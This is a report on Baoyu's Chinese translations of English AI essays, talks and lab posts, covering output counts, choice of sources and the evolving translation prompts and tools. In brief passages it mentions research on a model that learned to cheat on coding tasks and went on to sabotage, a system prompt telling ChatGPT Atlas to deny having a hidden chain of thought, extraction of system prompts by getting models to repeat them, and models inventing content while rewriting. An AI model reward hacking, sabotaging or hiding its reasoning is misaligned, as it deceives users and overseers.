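# Baoyu's Chinese translations of Western AI essays, talks and lab publications

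## Who is Baoyu, and how much has been published?

Baoyu (宝玉) is the online name of a writer on AI and software who translates English essays, talks and company publications into Chinese. The translations appear on a personal website, baoyu.io, alongside Baoyu's original articles. Baoyu also posts on X as @dotey, on the Chinese microblog Weibo, and through a WeChat account called 宝玉AI. Baoyu uses language models for much of the translating and publishes the instructions they are given. Based on the dates on the site's entries, Baoyu published roughly 550 translations between April 2024 and December 2025, though the true number could be well above or below that.

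In a short X profile shown beside a post of 19 April, 宝玉 (2026) gives the occupation "Prompt Engineer" and the aim of learning and spreading knowledge about AI, software engineering and engineering management. (A prompt is the written instructions a person gives a language model.) Baoyu's blog adds some details. In March 2024 Baoyu posted a foreword written for a Chinese-language introduction to building applications on GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A post that August describes the code editors Baoyu has used, from Windows Notepad, through syntax highlighting and autocompletion, to AI that writes the code. In December 2024 Baoyu was building an app for editing subtitles and answering a reader's request for advice for newly promoted technical managers. A year later Baoyu spoke at FEDay, a front-end developers' conference, about a team whose AI agent worked technically but failed as a product. In this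 report, an agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools.

It is harder to say exactly when the AI translations began, but it was before spring 2024. On 22 March 2024 Baoyu posted a translation prompt for many languages and said it also used the three-step method, so an earlier version must have existed. By the first week of April, translations were appearing at a rate of more than one a day. The count below leaves out any from before April.

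### The channels and their readers

baoyu.io has two sections. Baoyu captions one "translations", meaning technology articles that seemed worth translating, and the other "blog", for original writing. The front page merges the two in date order, 50 entries to a listing page, each with a title, a date and a few opening lines.

Baoyu's posts on X are shorter and more conversational. In the April 2026 post, which is typical, Baoyu endorses another user's complaint about stilted AI-written Chinese and adds one sentence explaining the problem. Baoyu also uses X to gather material for the site. At the end of 2025, Baoyu asked followers there three questions about the year in AI, then spent an hour or two sorting the replies into an article.

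Baoyu's Weibo activity shows up mostly in readers' questions. On 13 January 2025 Baoyu published several question-and-answer posts on the site, and in one of them a reader asked about Baoyu's remark on Weibo that prompts mattered less than before. The WeChat account carries full-length articles, including long retellings of interviews.

The same text can appear on more than one of these channels. In November 2025 Baoyu shared a prompt for turning plain posts from X or Weibo into blog articles with headings and bold type. Adding up the output of all four channels would therefore count some pieces two or three times.

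Baoyu's readers on X, Weibo and WeChat differ more than the texts posted there. China's authorities block X on the mainland, so Baoyu's followers on X are Chinese readers abroad, in Hong Kong or in Taiwan, plus mainland users with a VPN. Those VPN users are probably more likely than other mainland users to be programmers or to follow foreign technology news already. Weibo and WeChat are everyday services on the mainland and need no VPN. Even a large view count on X is therefore weak evidence about mainland readership.

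### What counts as a translation

A full translation covers the whole English original and keeps the author's "I". On 10 January 2025, for instance, Baoyu posted a Chinese version of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what powerful AI might do for the world. Its opening lines are in Amodei's first person, with no introduction from the translator.

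A digest is a Chinese article in which Baoyu retells an English text, talk or interview, often with comments. One example is 宝玉 (2026), *【栏目对话和访谈】Sebastian 和 Nathan 在 Lex Fridman 播客深度解读 AI 现状*, published on WeChat on 1 February. It retells a podcast of about four hours in which Lex Fridman interviews two AI researchers, Sebastian Raschka and Nathan Lambert. Baoyu introduces the guests by their books and jobs, then summarises the conversation in order, with short quotations and bracketed explanations of terms such as "scaling laws". The digest takes a few minutes to read and covers the arguments without reproducing the transcript.

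Baoyu sometimes translates an original and also writes an article about it. On 24 December 2025, Baoyu published a full translation of an essay on steel, steam and AI by Ivan Zhao, the founder of the software company Notion, and an article recommending and discussing it. Similar pairs appeared that autumn and winter for an Anthropic engineering post, a Shopify engineering post, an Amazon engineer's account of coding with agents, and a two-part essay on the ironies of automation. Counting entries therefore overstates how many English originals Baoyu has covered.

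Video is the hardest form to identify from the listings. On 20 December 2024 Baoyu posted an entry on the broadcast that introduced OpenAI's o3 model, the last in the company's twelve-day launch series. The entry's opening refers to "this video" and names the presenters. Other entries are clearly transcripts of talks. It is impossible to tell from a title and two lines of summary whether Chinese subtitles came with the video, so the count treats all of these entries as text.

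Baoyu's work also includes a smaller set of system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. On 24 January 2025, Baoyu posted the system prompt for Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, once in English and once in Chinese.

Baoyu also writes original posts. In one from 7 July 2024, Baoyu argues that most people need a workflow suited to AI more than they need an agent. Baoyu published an English version that October.

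### Credit and permission

Digests tend to name their sources early. The WeChat piece names the podcast, the host and both guests. On the site, a December 2025 article about the origins of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code says it draws mainly on an interview feature by the technology writer Gergely Orosz, and the October article on the Amazon team names its engineer, Joe Mag.

Full translations give less information about their sources, at least in the part a browsing reader sees. Of the 29 pieces in the translations section dated between 20 October and 20 December 2025, one gives its author's full name in the title (Chris Loy, on context engineering) and another gives a first name (Andrej, on doing well in university courses). Several more name a company. The rest open in the author's voice. There may still be a credit or link inside the article, where a translator would normally put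 one.

There is no mention of permission in these titles and openings, or in the opening of the WeChat digest, which Baoyu published under WeChat's "original" (原创) badge. That badge is easier to defend on a retelling than on a full translation, because copyright law generally gives authors the right to authorise translations. Some of the originals don't raise this issue, such as the American executive order on AI infrastructure that Baoyu translated in January 2025, which has no copyright in the United States because it is a US government text. For the blog posts and magazine features, the lack of a permission note doesn't show whether Baoyu asked.

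### Counting the output

The obvious way to count the translations is by the [译] ("translated") label that Baoyu used to put in titles. One listing page covers the 18 days from 9 to 26 January 2025, and 24 of its 50 entries carry the label. At that rate, Baoyu would publish about 490 translations a year (24 ÷ 18 × 365).

The page for 20 October to 20 December 2025 covers 62 days and also has 50 entries, none of which has the label. Baoyu was still translating but had stopped using the label, which goes back at least to April 2024 and had disappeared by late August 2025.

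A better method is to take the merged front page and remove everything that also appears in the blog section. Whatever remains belongs to the translations section, whether or not it is labelled. As a check, doing this for January 2025 leaves 25 of the 50 entries, which are the 24 labelled ones and an unlabelled piece by the AI educator Andrew Ng. For October to December, 29 entries remain, so Baoyu kept translating, but at about a third of January's monthly pace.

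The same method works for a page from late summer 2025. For spring 2024 the labels are enough, because Baoyu applied them consistently then. (Two chapters of Stanford's AI Index that Baoyu posted in English that April are left out.)

| Period | Days | Translations | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–30 April 2024 | 30 | 48 | 1.6 |
| 1–30 May 2024 | 30 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 9–26 January 2025 | 18 | 25 | 1.4 |
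| 25 August–24 September 2025 | 31 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 20 October–20 December 2025 | 62 | 29 | 0.5 |
| Total | 171 | 151 | 0.9 |

That makes 151 translations that anyone can check by title. The five periods counted cover 171 of the 629 days from 1 April 2024 to 20 December 2025, and the same rate over all 629 days would give about 555 translations (151 ÷ 171 × 629). This estimate is very uncertain because the rate varies sharply, falling from 48 translations in April 2024 to 14 in May. The total would be about 365 if the other 458 days matched the slowest of the five periods, and about 885 if they matched the fastest.

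Extending the figure into 2026 takes more guesswork. The latest listing page in the count runs to 3 January 2026 and adds 17 entries dated from 20 December onwards. Only three look like full translations, while seven are digests of English material, including a Stack Overflow developer survey and tips from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Two weeks over Christmas is a small sample, but the February podcast piece on WeChat is also a digest. If full translations had continued at the late-2025 rate, the 350 days to 5 December 2026 would add about 160, bringing the total since April 2024 to a little over 700. This total is much less reliable than the 555. If Baoyu has moved towards digests, it is too high for full translations and leaves out most of Baoyu's current work from English sources.

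Other errors skew the count in known directions. Subtracting the blog section's entries leaves out the translations filed there. These include Melinda Gates's 2024 commencement speech at Stanford and at least three translations on the autumn 2025 page: two system prompts and an Anthropic post on connecting agents to tools. Counting those three would raise the autumn figure from 29 to 32. Each listing page also stops after its fiftieth entry, sometimes partway through a day, so the January page omits at least two blog posts from 9 January and may omit a translation.

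Multiplying the number of listing pages by 50 would be quicker, but it gives only a rough total for everything on the site, including English prompts and reader questions. An entry's position also shifts whenever Baoyu posts something new. Neither method includes translations that Baoyu posted only on X or Weibo, which could be a large share of the short posts and subtitled clips.

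## Which English-language texts and talks does Baoyu choose?

Baoyu mostly chooses practical writing for people who build software with AI. In late 2025 nearly half of the full translations were about coding with agents or building them, and Anthropic supplied more of the translations than any other company. Only 5 of 58 translations, on a generous count, deal with AI safety or governance. These figures cover the site's entries from 9 to 26 January 2025 (50 entries) and from 20 October 2025 to 3 January 2026 (67 entries), but not the nine months between.

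### Sources and subjects

Of the 117 entries, 58 are full translations, 15 are digests of English material and 8 are companies' system prompts, in English or Chinese. The other 36 are mainly Baoyu's own articles, prompts and answers to readers, with a few pieces based on conversations in Chinese.

| Source | January 2025 | October 2025–January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and its staff | 1 | 6 |
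| OpenAI | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 5 |
| Other English-language material | 26 | 36 |
| Baoyu's own writing and Chinese sources | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 50 | 67 |

The large "other" row contains mostly newsletters and personal blogs, plus some investors' reports, a few academic papers and one government order. Four of January's translations came from Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, and Baoyu posted three of them on the same day.

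By autumn Baoyu had dropped the [译] label, so the 33 translations from that period had to be identified in some other way. Most are easy to match to an English original. For example, a guide to writing good documentation opens with the same two sentences as a guide in OpenAI's cookbook for developers. Three have no identified original: a piece on how Chrome's designers first thought about browsing history, a collection of writing advice and a guide to visual design. They count as translations because Baoyu put them in the translations section. The 33 also include an Anthropic post that Baoyu filed under the blog.

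| Subject of full translations | January 2025 | October 2025–January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI and building with it, including coding agents | 3 | 15 |
| AI products, start-ups and investment | 8 | 4 |
| Models, research and the direction of AI | 4 | 1 |
| Work, organisations and the economy | 1 | 4 |
| Safety, risk and governance | 3 | 2 |
| Subjects other than AI | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 25 | 33 |

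Some pieces would fit in two rows, and moving a few of them would change the smaller numbers a lot. But the shift from start-up advice to coding agents is probably too big to be a result of how the pieces were sorted. It may reflect changes in the field as much as Baoyu's taste, since coding agents improved greatly during 2025 and English-language writers had much more to say about them by the end of the year.

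More than a fifth of the translations aren't about AI. They include an essay on using an old Mac Mini for vintage games, an explanation of why Cloudflare's free web hosting is so generous, and a formula for getting lucky more often.

### Anthropic's guides for developers

Between 5 and 27 November 2025, Baoyu posted translations of five pieces published by Anthropic for developers on how to build things with its model, Claude.

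The first is about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Once a developer adds MCP to an agent, it can connect to any tool that supports the standard. According to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, developers now routinely give agents access to hundreds or thousands of tools. In his link-blog entry *4th November 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) identified two problems with this. The tool descriptions fill up the agent's context, the limited text a model can work with at once, before the agent uses any tool. When an agent chains several tools together, each tool's output also passes through that context. Anthropic's solution is to have the agent write code that calls the tools, so that it loads only the descriptions it needs and handles bulky data outside the model. In the company's example, this cuts the text the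 model processes from 150,000 tokens (word fragments) to 2,000. Baoyu's translation is dated 5 November, the day after Willison's entry.

The second piece, which Baoyu posted on 10 November, introduces the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that lets developers build on the software behind Claude Code. It describes an agent's work as a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result. Anthropic had published the original on 29 September, 42 days earlier.

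Baoyu's 13 November translation is of a piece on web design that came out the day before. Language models asked for a landing page without further guidance tend to produce one with the Inter typeface, a purple gradient on white and very little animation. Anthropic's remedy is a Skill, a set of instructions that Claude loads only when a task needs them. A short Skill on typography, colour, motion and backgrounds is enough to produce more distinctive pages.

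The remaining two extend the same ideas to larger jobs. The 25 November translation covers three features for agents with many tools: searching for a tool when it is needed, calling tools from code, and giving the model examples of correct calls. The 27 November translation is about projects that take hours or days, which an agent has to continue after its context fills up and it loses track of earlier work. In Anthropic's method, the first session sets up the project with a list of features to build and a progress file. Each later session reads the file, builds and tests one feature, then records what it did. Anthropic published the originals on 24 and 26 November.

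Four of the five translations came out one day after the original, though with only calendar dates available, "one day" could mean a few hours or nearly two days. Baoyu's January 2025 translation of the US order on AI infrastructure also appeared the day after President Biden signed it, and the transcript of a keynote given in Tokyo on 8 January was available in Chinese by the 13th.

Baoyu often translates older texts too. The translation of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* came about three months after the original, and one of the Latent Space essays, on building a "Copilot for X", dates from 2023. Baoyu seems to follow a few sources closely and also translate older pieces when he or she comes across them.

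Eight of the 51 autumn entries based on English material are about Anthropic's tools. Besides the company's own posts, they include an outside engineer's detailed explanation of Skills, the digest on Claude Code's origins and the one on Boris Cherny's tips.

### OpenAI's guides, launches and system prompts

The main OpenAI text is a guide to building an "AI-native" engineering team, which Baoyu posted on 22 November 2025. For each stage of software development, from planning to maintenance, it sets out what engineers can delegate to a coding agent, what they should review and what they should keep responsibility for. Its subject is close to that of the Anthropic pieces, but it is aimed more at managers. A digest that December covered how four people built the Android version of OpenAI's video app Sora in 28 days, with AI writing 85% of the code.

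Besides the o3 broadcast, Baoyu covered the one before it in OpenAI's December 2024 launch series. In that broadcast, product chief Kevin Weil and two colleagues show the ChatGPT desktop app working with other programs. Both entries carry the date of the final broadcast. Baoyu numbered the entries as a series, which suggests coverage of earlier days, but any such entries would predate the listings examined here.

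The system prompts followed product launches just as quickly. The Operator prompt appeared on Baoyu's site a day after the product's release. A Chinese version of the prompt for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, appeared on 22 October 2025, also a day after release. The Atlas prompt tells the model to identify itself as GPT-5 even if a user tries to persuade it otherwise, and to deny having any hidden chain of thought. Users often obtain such prompts by getting a model to repeat its instructions, so the texts may be incomplete. Four of the eight system prompts are for Google products and three are for OpenAI products.

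Neither period includes an OpenAI guide to prompting. The closest is a post from 7 January 2025, just before the first period, about three official sample apps, one of which extracts information from CVs. The next day Baoyu told readers to stop being superstitious about prompts, saying it was enough to describe the problem clearly, give enough context and break the problem into small enough pieces. That view might have made prompting guides less appealing to translate by then, but it isn't evidence about 2023 or 2024, when they were more in demand.

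### Andrej Karpathy

The one text by Andrej Karpathy that Baoyu posted in the two periods, on 20 October 2025, is an old page of advice for undergraduates on doing well in their courses. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, is well known for talks explaining language models.

Karpathy lists several of the talks on a personal website, including *Intro to Large Language Models* and *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. A few searches found no Baoyu versions of those two, *State of GPT* or the talk on "Software 3.0". This is only weak evidence that Baoyu skipped them, because search engines index few of baoyu.io's pages, and a subtitled video on X or Weibo might never have had a page there. The talks also fall outside the periods counted here. Karpathy gave *State of GPT* and *Intro to Large Language Models* in 2023, *Deep Dive* in February 2025 and the "Software 3.0"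 talk in June 2025. Given how much Baoyu translates, it would be surprising if Baoyu had translated none of the four.

TraeAI's *Andrej Karpathy*, a page of machine-written summaries, doesn't settle the matter either. Its 30 items linked to Karpathy include a Chinese retelling of a conversation with him, but that comes from a podcast unconnected with Baoyu. The only Baoyu article there is about managing engineers, based on advice from Anthropic's Fiona Fung. The page also describes Karpathy as OpenAI's former chief scientist, a job that Ilya Sutskever held, so it is useful at most for finding sources to check.

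### Founders and researchers

Baoyu's own listings include an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Sutskever, posted on 26 November 2025, a day after the interview was released. Baoyu posted it under a title to the effect that the age of scaling was over. Sutskever argued that AI companies had spent about five years getting predictable gains from more data and computing power, and that further progress would need new research ideas.

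Two essays by Lukas Petersson from January 2025 take a more favourable view of scale. They apply "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, to start-ups. Sutton argued that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Petersson thinks many founders are repeating AI researchers' mistake by building elaborate software around today's models to make them reliable at one task. He expects a better model to make that software unnecessary. In the second essay, he predicts that specialised products will reach the market first but lose to general ones in most industries.

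Baoyu also translated people who disagree on this question, and the choices don't amount to a position. The "Copilot for X" essay, posted between Petersson's second essay and the end of January, advises companies to control their own models and invest in fast infrastructure for a specific product. A November translation is about why some "AI wrappers", products built on another company's model, become billion-dollar businesses while others disappear.

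In an essay on steel, steam and AI that Baoyu translated, Ivan Zhao points out that early factory owners replaced their water wheels with steam engines but changed nothing else. The large gains came later, when they redesigned the factory around the new power source. Zhao thinks most companies are still at the first stage with AI, adding chatbots to work organised for people.

### Safety, risk and governance

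Five of the 58 full translations, or 9%, fall under safety, risk and governance. That is generous, because three of them are only partly about it:

- *Machines of Loving Grace* (10 January 2025) is mainly about what could go right.
- The US order on AI infrastructure (15 January 2025) is government policy, but its main purpose is to get data centres and power supplies built.
- An essay on the eve of AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can (22 January 2025), is largely a forecast. It does end by asking readers to help the transition go well.

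The other two are the essays on the ironies of automation, from 16 December 2025. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job leaves people to supervise the machine and step in when it fails, but deprives them of the practice they need to do so. The essays apply this to people supervising AI agents. If only these two are counted, the share falls to about 3%.

Baoyu's site has no entries for two Anthropic publications from November 2025, the same month as the five developer guides. One was research in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to behave badly in other ways, including sabotage. The other was a report on hackers using Claude Code for espionage. These omissions are better evidence of Baoyu's preferences than the percentage is. Baoyu was evidently reading Anthropic's output closely at the time, so the most likely explanation is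 a preference for material developers can use. The espionage report may have had a further drawback for someone writing on WeChat and Weibo, because Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Baoyu may still have mentioned either publication on X.

Amodei's later writing would be a good test of that preference. In *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, madplay explains that the January 2026 essay turns from the benefits of powerful AI to what could go badly wrong if it arrives before society is ready. Amodei lists it as an essay on confronting and overcoming the risks. A single search found no Baoyu translation.

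That search did turn up 宝玉 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei 访谈*, a digest of Amodei's interview with Patel that Baoyu published on WeChat on 15 February. Its introduction includes regulation and the rivalry between the US and China among the main questions. The six highlights that follow are about other things:

- how reinforcement learning improves with scale
- how much AI speeds up coding (15–20% overall, in Amodei's estimate)
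- when a "country of geniuses" in a data centre might arrive
- how AI companies make money
- how fast businesses adopt AI
- Anthropic's internal culture

So even when a source covers governance, Baoyu may give it less prominence than technology and business.

Three other obvious candidates are missing from the two periods checked: Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), the forecast "AI 2027", and the best-known essays by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. All of them came out at other times, so Baoyu could well have translated some of them outside those periods.

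### Baoyu's reasons

The site's caption says the articles seemed worth translating, and Baoyu gives other reasons mostly in the digests and companion articles. Baoyu recommended Zhao's essay because nobody knows where AI is going and earlier industrial revolutions might offer some guidance. An essay on whether designers should code, by Karri Saarinen, the founder of the software company Linear, resonated with Baoyu, who noted that the argument comes back every few years. Baoyu wrote that Bainbridge's predictions were coming true word for word in AI agents.

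Baoyu sometimes chooses material partly because it is popular. Baoyu introduced one January 2025 digest by saying that the discussion it covered was very popular on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and introduced the digest on Cherny's tips by saying that many people had been asking how Cherny used Claude Code.

Baoyu's reading seems to directly influence Baoyu's own writing. On 16 January 2025, Baoyu published a translation predicting strong demand for AI product managers, alongside an original article suggesting that product managers who understand AI might be the most valuable people of the AI era. A month after the November pieces on Skills, Baoyu published a comparison of Skills with subagents, the helper agents that a main agent hands work to. Baoyu may translate partly to study, and may choose material useful to working programmers because Baoyu is one.

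## How are the articles and videos translated?

A language model does most of Baoyu's translating, and Baoyu has published successive versions of its instructions since September 2023. The early versions had the model translate literally and then improve the result. In January 2025 Baoyu began recommending that the model rewrite the text in Chinese instead, and by that autumn some published translations contained explanations that the originals lack. This probably makes the translations easier to read, but readers can't always tell what Baoyu or the model has added. Baoyu has described much less of the process for videos.

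| Version | What goes in | What the model does | What comes out | Fault Baoyu wanted to cure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two rounds, September 2023 | English news paragraphs | Translates literally, then freely | Both versions | Machine-sounding Chinese |
| Three steps, by March 2024 | Text in any language | Translates literally, lists problems, translates freely | Draft, critique and final version | Awkward or unclear phrasing in the draft |
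| Revised three steps, after May 2024 | Text, link, image or PDF | The same, with a more specific critique | Three tagged parts | Failed links, replies in English, vague criticism |
| Paged output, after May 2024 | A long article | The same three steps, one page at a time | Numbered pages | Summaries in place of translations |
| One sentence, January 2025 | Any text | Rewrites it in Chinese | The final version only | Stiff Chinese and complicated prompts |
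| Rewriting in steps, December 2025 | An article | Rewrites, then apparently proofreads and polishes | A Chinese article | Stiff Chinese and the limits of a single pass |
| baoyu-translate, 2026 | Text, file or link | One to four stages, depending on the mode | A translation, usually with working files | Inconsistent terms, and one method for every text |

The site's listings don't record which version produced which article, so matching them up is guesswork based on dates.

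### Literal first, then free

宝玉's *English News Translation Expert*, in the assistant directory of the chat app LobeChat, is an English copy of the first prompt. It links to Baoyu's original X post, whose ID number encodes the date 28 September 2023, so Baoyu was working on AI translation about six months before the March 2024 prompt. Under the prompt, the model acts as a translator for the Chinese editions of The New York Times and The Economist. It first translates literally, leaving nothing out, then paraphrases its draft in more idiomatic Chinese.

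By March 2024 Baoyu had added a critique between the two rounds. In *一个相对通用的翻译 Prompt，可以适用于多种不同的语言翻译*, a prompt for any pair of languages, the model lists non-native expressions, awkward phrasing and unclear passages before it writes the free version. The critique probably helps because a model produces text in order and can't go back to fix an earlier sentence. It can, however, use a draft and a list of its faults in the context to make a second attempt.

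Baoyu also ran a custom version of ChatGPT for translating technology articles. Users complained that it sometimes failed to fetch a link or replied in English, and Baoyu thought changes in OpenAI's GPT-4o model might be the cause. In *翻译 GPT 的提示词更新和优化*, Baoyu responds by writing the instructions in English, which GPT follows more reliably, and putting the most important ones at the beginning and end.

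The critique also became more specific, and the model now has to suggest improvements in accuracy, fluency, style and terminology. Baoyu credits this idea to a translation agent by Andrew Ng. According to *最佳 AI 翻译工作流* by 米开朗基杨, that agent translates a text, criticises the result and uses the criticism to improve it. Baoyu's March prompt already followed that order, so Baoyu probably borrowed mainly the four headings.

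Baoyu also started putting each part of the output between start and end tags. Baoyu had previously separated the parts with headings, which were easy to confuse with the article's own headings. A missing end tag also shows that the model stopped early, for example after three of four paragraphs.

Baoyu kept the process to three steps after repeated testing. More polishing might improve the Chinese slightly, but would take more time and tokens. Baoyu published no scores or paired samples from these tests, so the case for three steps rests on Baoyu's judgement.

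The prompt also has a glossary of 11 terms. For instance, "prompt" is always translated as 提示词 and "AI agent" as AI 智能体. "Transformer", the type of neural network behind most language models, stays in English because a model might otherwise translate it as 变压器, the electrical device. Users of the custom ChatGPT couldn't add their own terms.

The sentence in this table is the author's own illustration of the three steps, not one of Baoyu's examples.

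| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| English | The new model is a game changer, but it won't move the needle for teams drowning in legacy code. |
| Literal translation | 新模型是一个游戏规则改变者，但它不会为淹没在遗留代码中的团队移动指针。 |
| Critique | 游戏规则改变者 copies "game changer" word for word. 移动指针 ("move the pointer") doesn't mean "make a difference" in Chinese. The long description before 团队 ("teams") is awkward. |
| Free translation | 新模型带来了颠覆性的变化，但对深陷遗留代码的团队来说，帮助并不大。 |

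The last line roughly means "The new model brings disruptive change, but for teams stuck deep in legacy code it isn't much help." The literal version is clumsy, and it could mislead a software engineer into thinking the sentence is about computer memory, because 指针 is also the programming term for a pointer.

### Getting past summaries

With long articles, GPT-4o would also get "lazy", as Baoyu put it, and summarise the text instead of translating it. Baoyu had once written a plug-in that split articles automatically, but OpenAI's frequent website changes broke it, and splitting articles by hand was a nuisance.

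In *GPT 无法翻译超长内容的提示词优化尝试*, Baoyu has the model split its translation into pages. Each reply contains one page, inside a tag that gives the page number and a marker called "more", which is true if any text remains. The user sends "continue" or "c" to get the next page. Baoyu's prompt includes two examples of the format, one for a short text and one for a long text. A very long Google Cloud article on business uses of generative AI took six "continue" commands.

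At first, Baoyu also asked GPT for the total number of pages, but GPT is bad at maths, and one test ran to 20 pages. With only the "more" marker, the model tends to translate as much as it can at a time. The published prompt still has a line requesting the total, apparently left over from that attempt.

Baoyu points out that the text still has to fit within the model's context. Each page also contains a draft and a critique, which use up that space quickly. The marker depends on the model's judgement, so if the model skips a section and then sets "more" to false, the user gets a translation that looks complete but is missing that section.

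### The best translation is rewriting

On 22 January 2025 Baoyu published a much shorter prompt, a single sentence instructing the model to respect the original meaning, keep the format and rewrite the text in simplified Chinese. Baoyu had come to think that the word "translate" was making the Chinese stiff, and compared this to English lessons at school, where pupils who have to translate a sentence stick to the English structure, while pupils who have to "rewrite in Chinese" work out the meaning and express it naturally.

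Baoyu's example was a sentence from the previous day's announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI wanted to "connect with firms" working on power, land, construction, equipment "and everything in between". In the rewritten version, as reposted in English, OpenAI hopes to "collaborate" with companies in those areas "and more". This is smoother, but collaborating is a bigger commitment than connecting, and "and more" adds areas beyond the list, while OpenAI meant the areas between the listed ones. The changes are small for a news post but would matter in a contract. Some of the difference may come from translating the Chinese back into English.

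By December 2025 Baoyu had brought back the separate steps. An article of 3 December on translating with AI opens with the principles that the best translation is rewriting and that good results take several steps. Proofreading and polishing seem to have been separate steps, since LonelyTrek mentions merging them in *Engineering an AI Translation Workflow*, a response to Baoyu's advice.

### baoyu-translate

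The 2026 tool, baoyu-translate, is a Skill that gives an agent these methods as a choice of modes. The skills.sh directory entry, *baoyu-translate* (2026), lists it as first seen on 6 March 2026. The full instructions are in Kortix's *baoyu translate*. Before the first translation, the user chooses a target language, mode, audience and style. The default style is "storytelling", while the "literal" style stays close to the original sentence structure.

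- **Quick mode** translates directly and is meant for short or informal texts.
- **Normal mode**, the default, first has the model analyse the subject, tone, terminology and likely difficulties.
- **Refined mode** adds a review, a revision and a final polish. The review only diagnoses problems, including inaccuracies and "Europeanized" Chinese, and the model fixes them in the next step.

In normal mode, the default, the model doesn't check its translation against the original unless the user then asks for a review by replying "refine". Refined mode saves the draft, critique and revision as separate files, so the user can trace a doubtful sentence back through each stage, though readers of the published article see only the final version.

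The tool's glossary is more flexible than the custom ChatGPT's. It combines a built-in English–Chinese list with the user's own terms and, for long texts, terms the model finds in the document.

In normal and refined modes, the tool splits texts of 4,000 words or more before translating them. The model first scans the whole document for names, technical terms and recurring phrases. A script then divides it into chunks of up to 5,000 words, between paragraphs or other natural blocks where possible. Each subagent gets the same glossary and background notes, plus a short description of where its chunk falls in the argument. The subagents translate the chunks at the same time, and the tool joins the results in order.

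A script splits the text, so a missing chunk should be easy to spot, unlike a missing section under the "more" system. The drawback is that no subagent sees how the others phrase things. A term that the first scan misses could still get a different translation in each chunk, so the shared notes don't make consistency "guaranteed", as Baoyu describes it in the instructions.

### Readability and added explanations

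The best argument for rewriting is that literal translation can produce very bad Chinese. In *鸭哥这条对 AI 分析的在理，很多 Codex 的黑话就是英文直译成中文带来的翻译腔* (2026), Baoyu blames literal translation from English for much of the strange jargon produced by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Baoyu was endorsing a post by 鸭哥, an X user who says AI-written Chinese is recognisable within two lines. 鸭哥's examples are grammatical and make sense but sound wrong. In one, a user is told that the data had validated their intuition and was "cleaner" than expected. In 鸭哥's experience, changing the model or the prompt doesn't fix the problem. If that also applies to translation, Baoyu's prompts can reduce translationese but probably not eliminate it.

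Rewriting also lets the translator help newcomers. Baoyu instructs the 2026 tool to add short explanations, in bold type and brackets, where readers may lack the background. This reverses the March 2024 prompt, in which Baoyu told the model not to add extraneous information. Published translations already included such explanations by autumn 2025.

Baoyu's November 2025 translation of Anthropic's article on code execution with MCP adds an explanation of the term "context window". The text shown in the site's listing describes it as a temporary whiteboard, with limited room, that the AI uses to "think" and "remember". Anthropic's article doesn't mention a whiteboard or explain the term, though it mentions that large documents can exceed the window's limits. The added explanation is reasonable and would help someone new to the subject.

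Nothing identifies the added text as an addition, and it addresses the reader as "you", as if Anthropic were speaking. The bold type doesn't set it apart, because two phrases translated from Anthropic's own text are also bold in the same sentence. Other changes make the passage more dramatic. Anthropic writes that the number of connected tools grows and agents slow down, but in the Chinese the number surges and the agents slow down seriously. The figures are accurate.

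A similar addition is harder to defend in the system prompt for ChatGPT Atlas, because people read system prompts for their exact wording. After the instruction to deny having a hidden chain of thought, the Chinese version has a bold comment in brackets explaining that this means denying the AI has an "inner monologue". The comment is almost certainly not part of OpenAI's prompt. The listing also has a stray letter D inside the Chinese word for "be sure to", which suggests nobody proofread this passage carefully.

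LonelyTrek found a more serious problem with rewriting. It produced very fluent translations, but capable models sometimes changed the meaning or made things up to make a sentence smoother. LonelyTrek considers that disastrous for legal documents and manuals, and went back to an accurate draft followed by a separate polish. LonelyTrek gives no examples or error counts, so it's hard to know how often this happens. The risk is lower for most of what Baoyu translates, but Baoyu has also translated a US executive order, which the tool's "literal" style would suit better.

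Labelling added explanations as translator's notes would solve much of the problem with them. Chinese publishers commonly mark such notes with 译注 or 译者注, and Baoyu could do the same by adding two or three characters to each one.

### The title of Machines of Loving Grace

Baoyu's title for Amodei's essay, 被仁慈所爱的机器, means "machines loved by benevolence". The passive pattern 被…所 wrongly makes the machines the ones being loved. In the Richard Brautigan poem that Amodei took his title from, the loving grace belongs to the machines, which watch over people and animals. *Reading Notes*, a 2026 blog post, uses 充满爱的机器 ("machines full of love"), which loses the idea of grace but correctly makes the machines the ones who love.

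From the main title alone, a Chinese reader might expect an essay about how people should treat machines. Baoyu's subtitle, about how AI can make the world better, makes that misreading less likely.

Rewriting probably didn't cause the mistranslation, because Baoyu posted the translation 12 days before publishing the one-sentence prompt. If Baoyu was still using the three-step method, the critique failed to catch the mistake. One title is little evidence of how accurate the translations are overall, but this one suggests that a critique by the same model can't replace a person comparing the two versions.

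### Videos and subtitles

Subtitling a talk involves transcribing the speech, dividing it into short lines, translating them, matching them to the video and checking the result. Baoyu has described a way of transcribing audio and part of an app for editing subtitles, but there is little detail on the steps in between.

The account of transcription, from 13 January 2025, describes how Baoyu turned a recorded conversation on X about AI coding into a formatted article. The workflow matched the words to the speakers, removed verbal tics and corrected wrong characters. It didn't require running a speech-recognition model such as Whisper on Baoyu's own computer. Nothing had to be translated or synchronised, because the conversation was in Chinese and the result was text.

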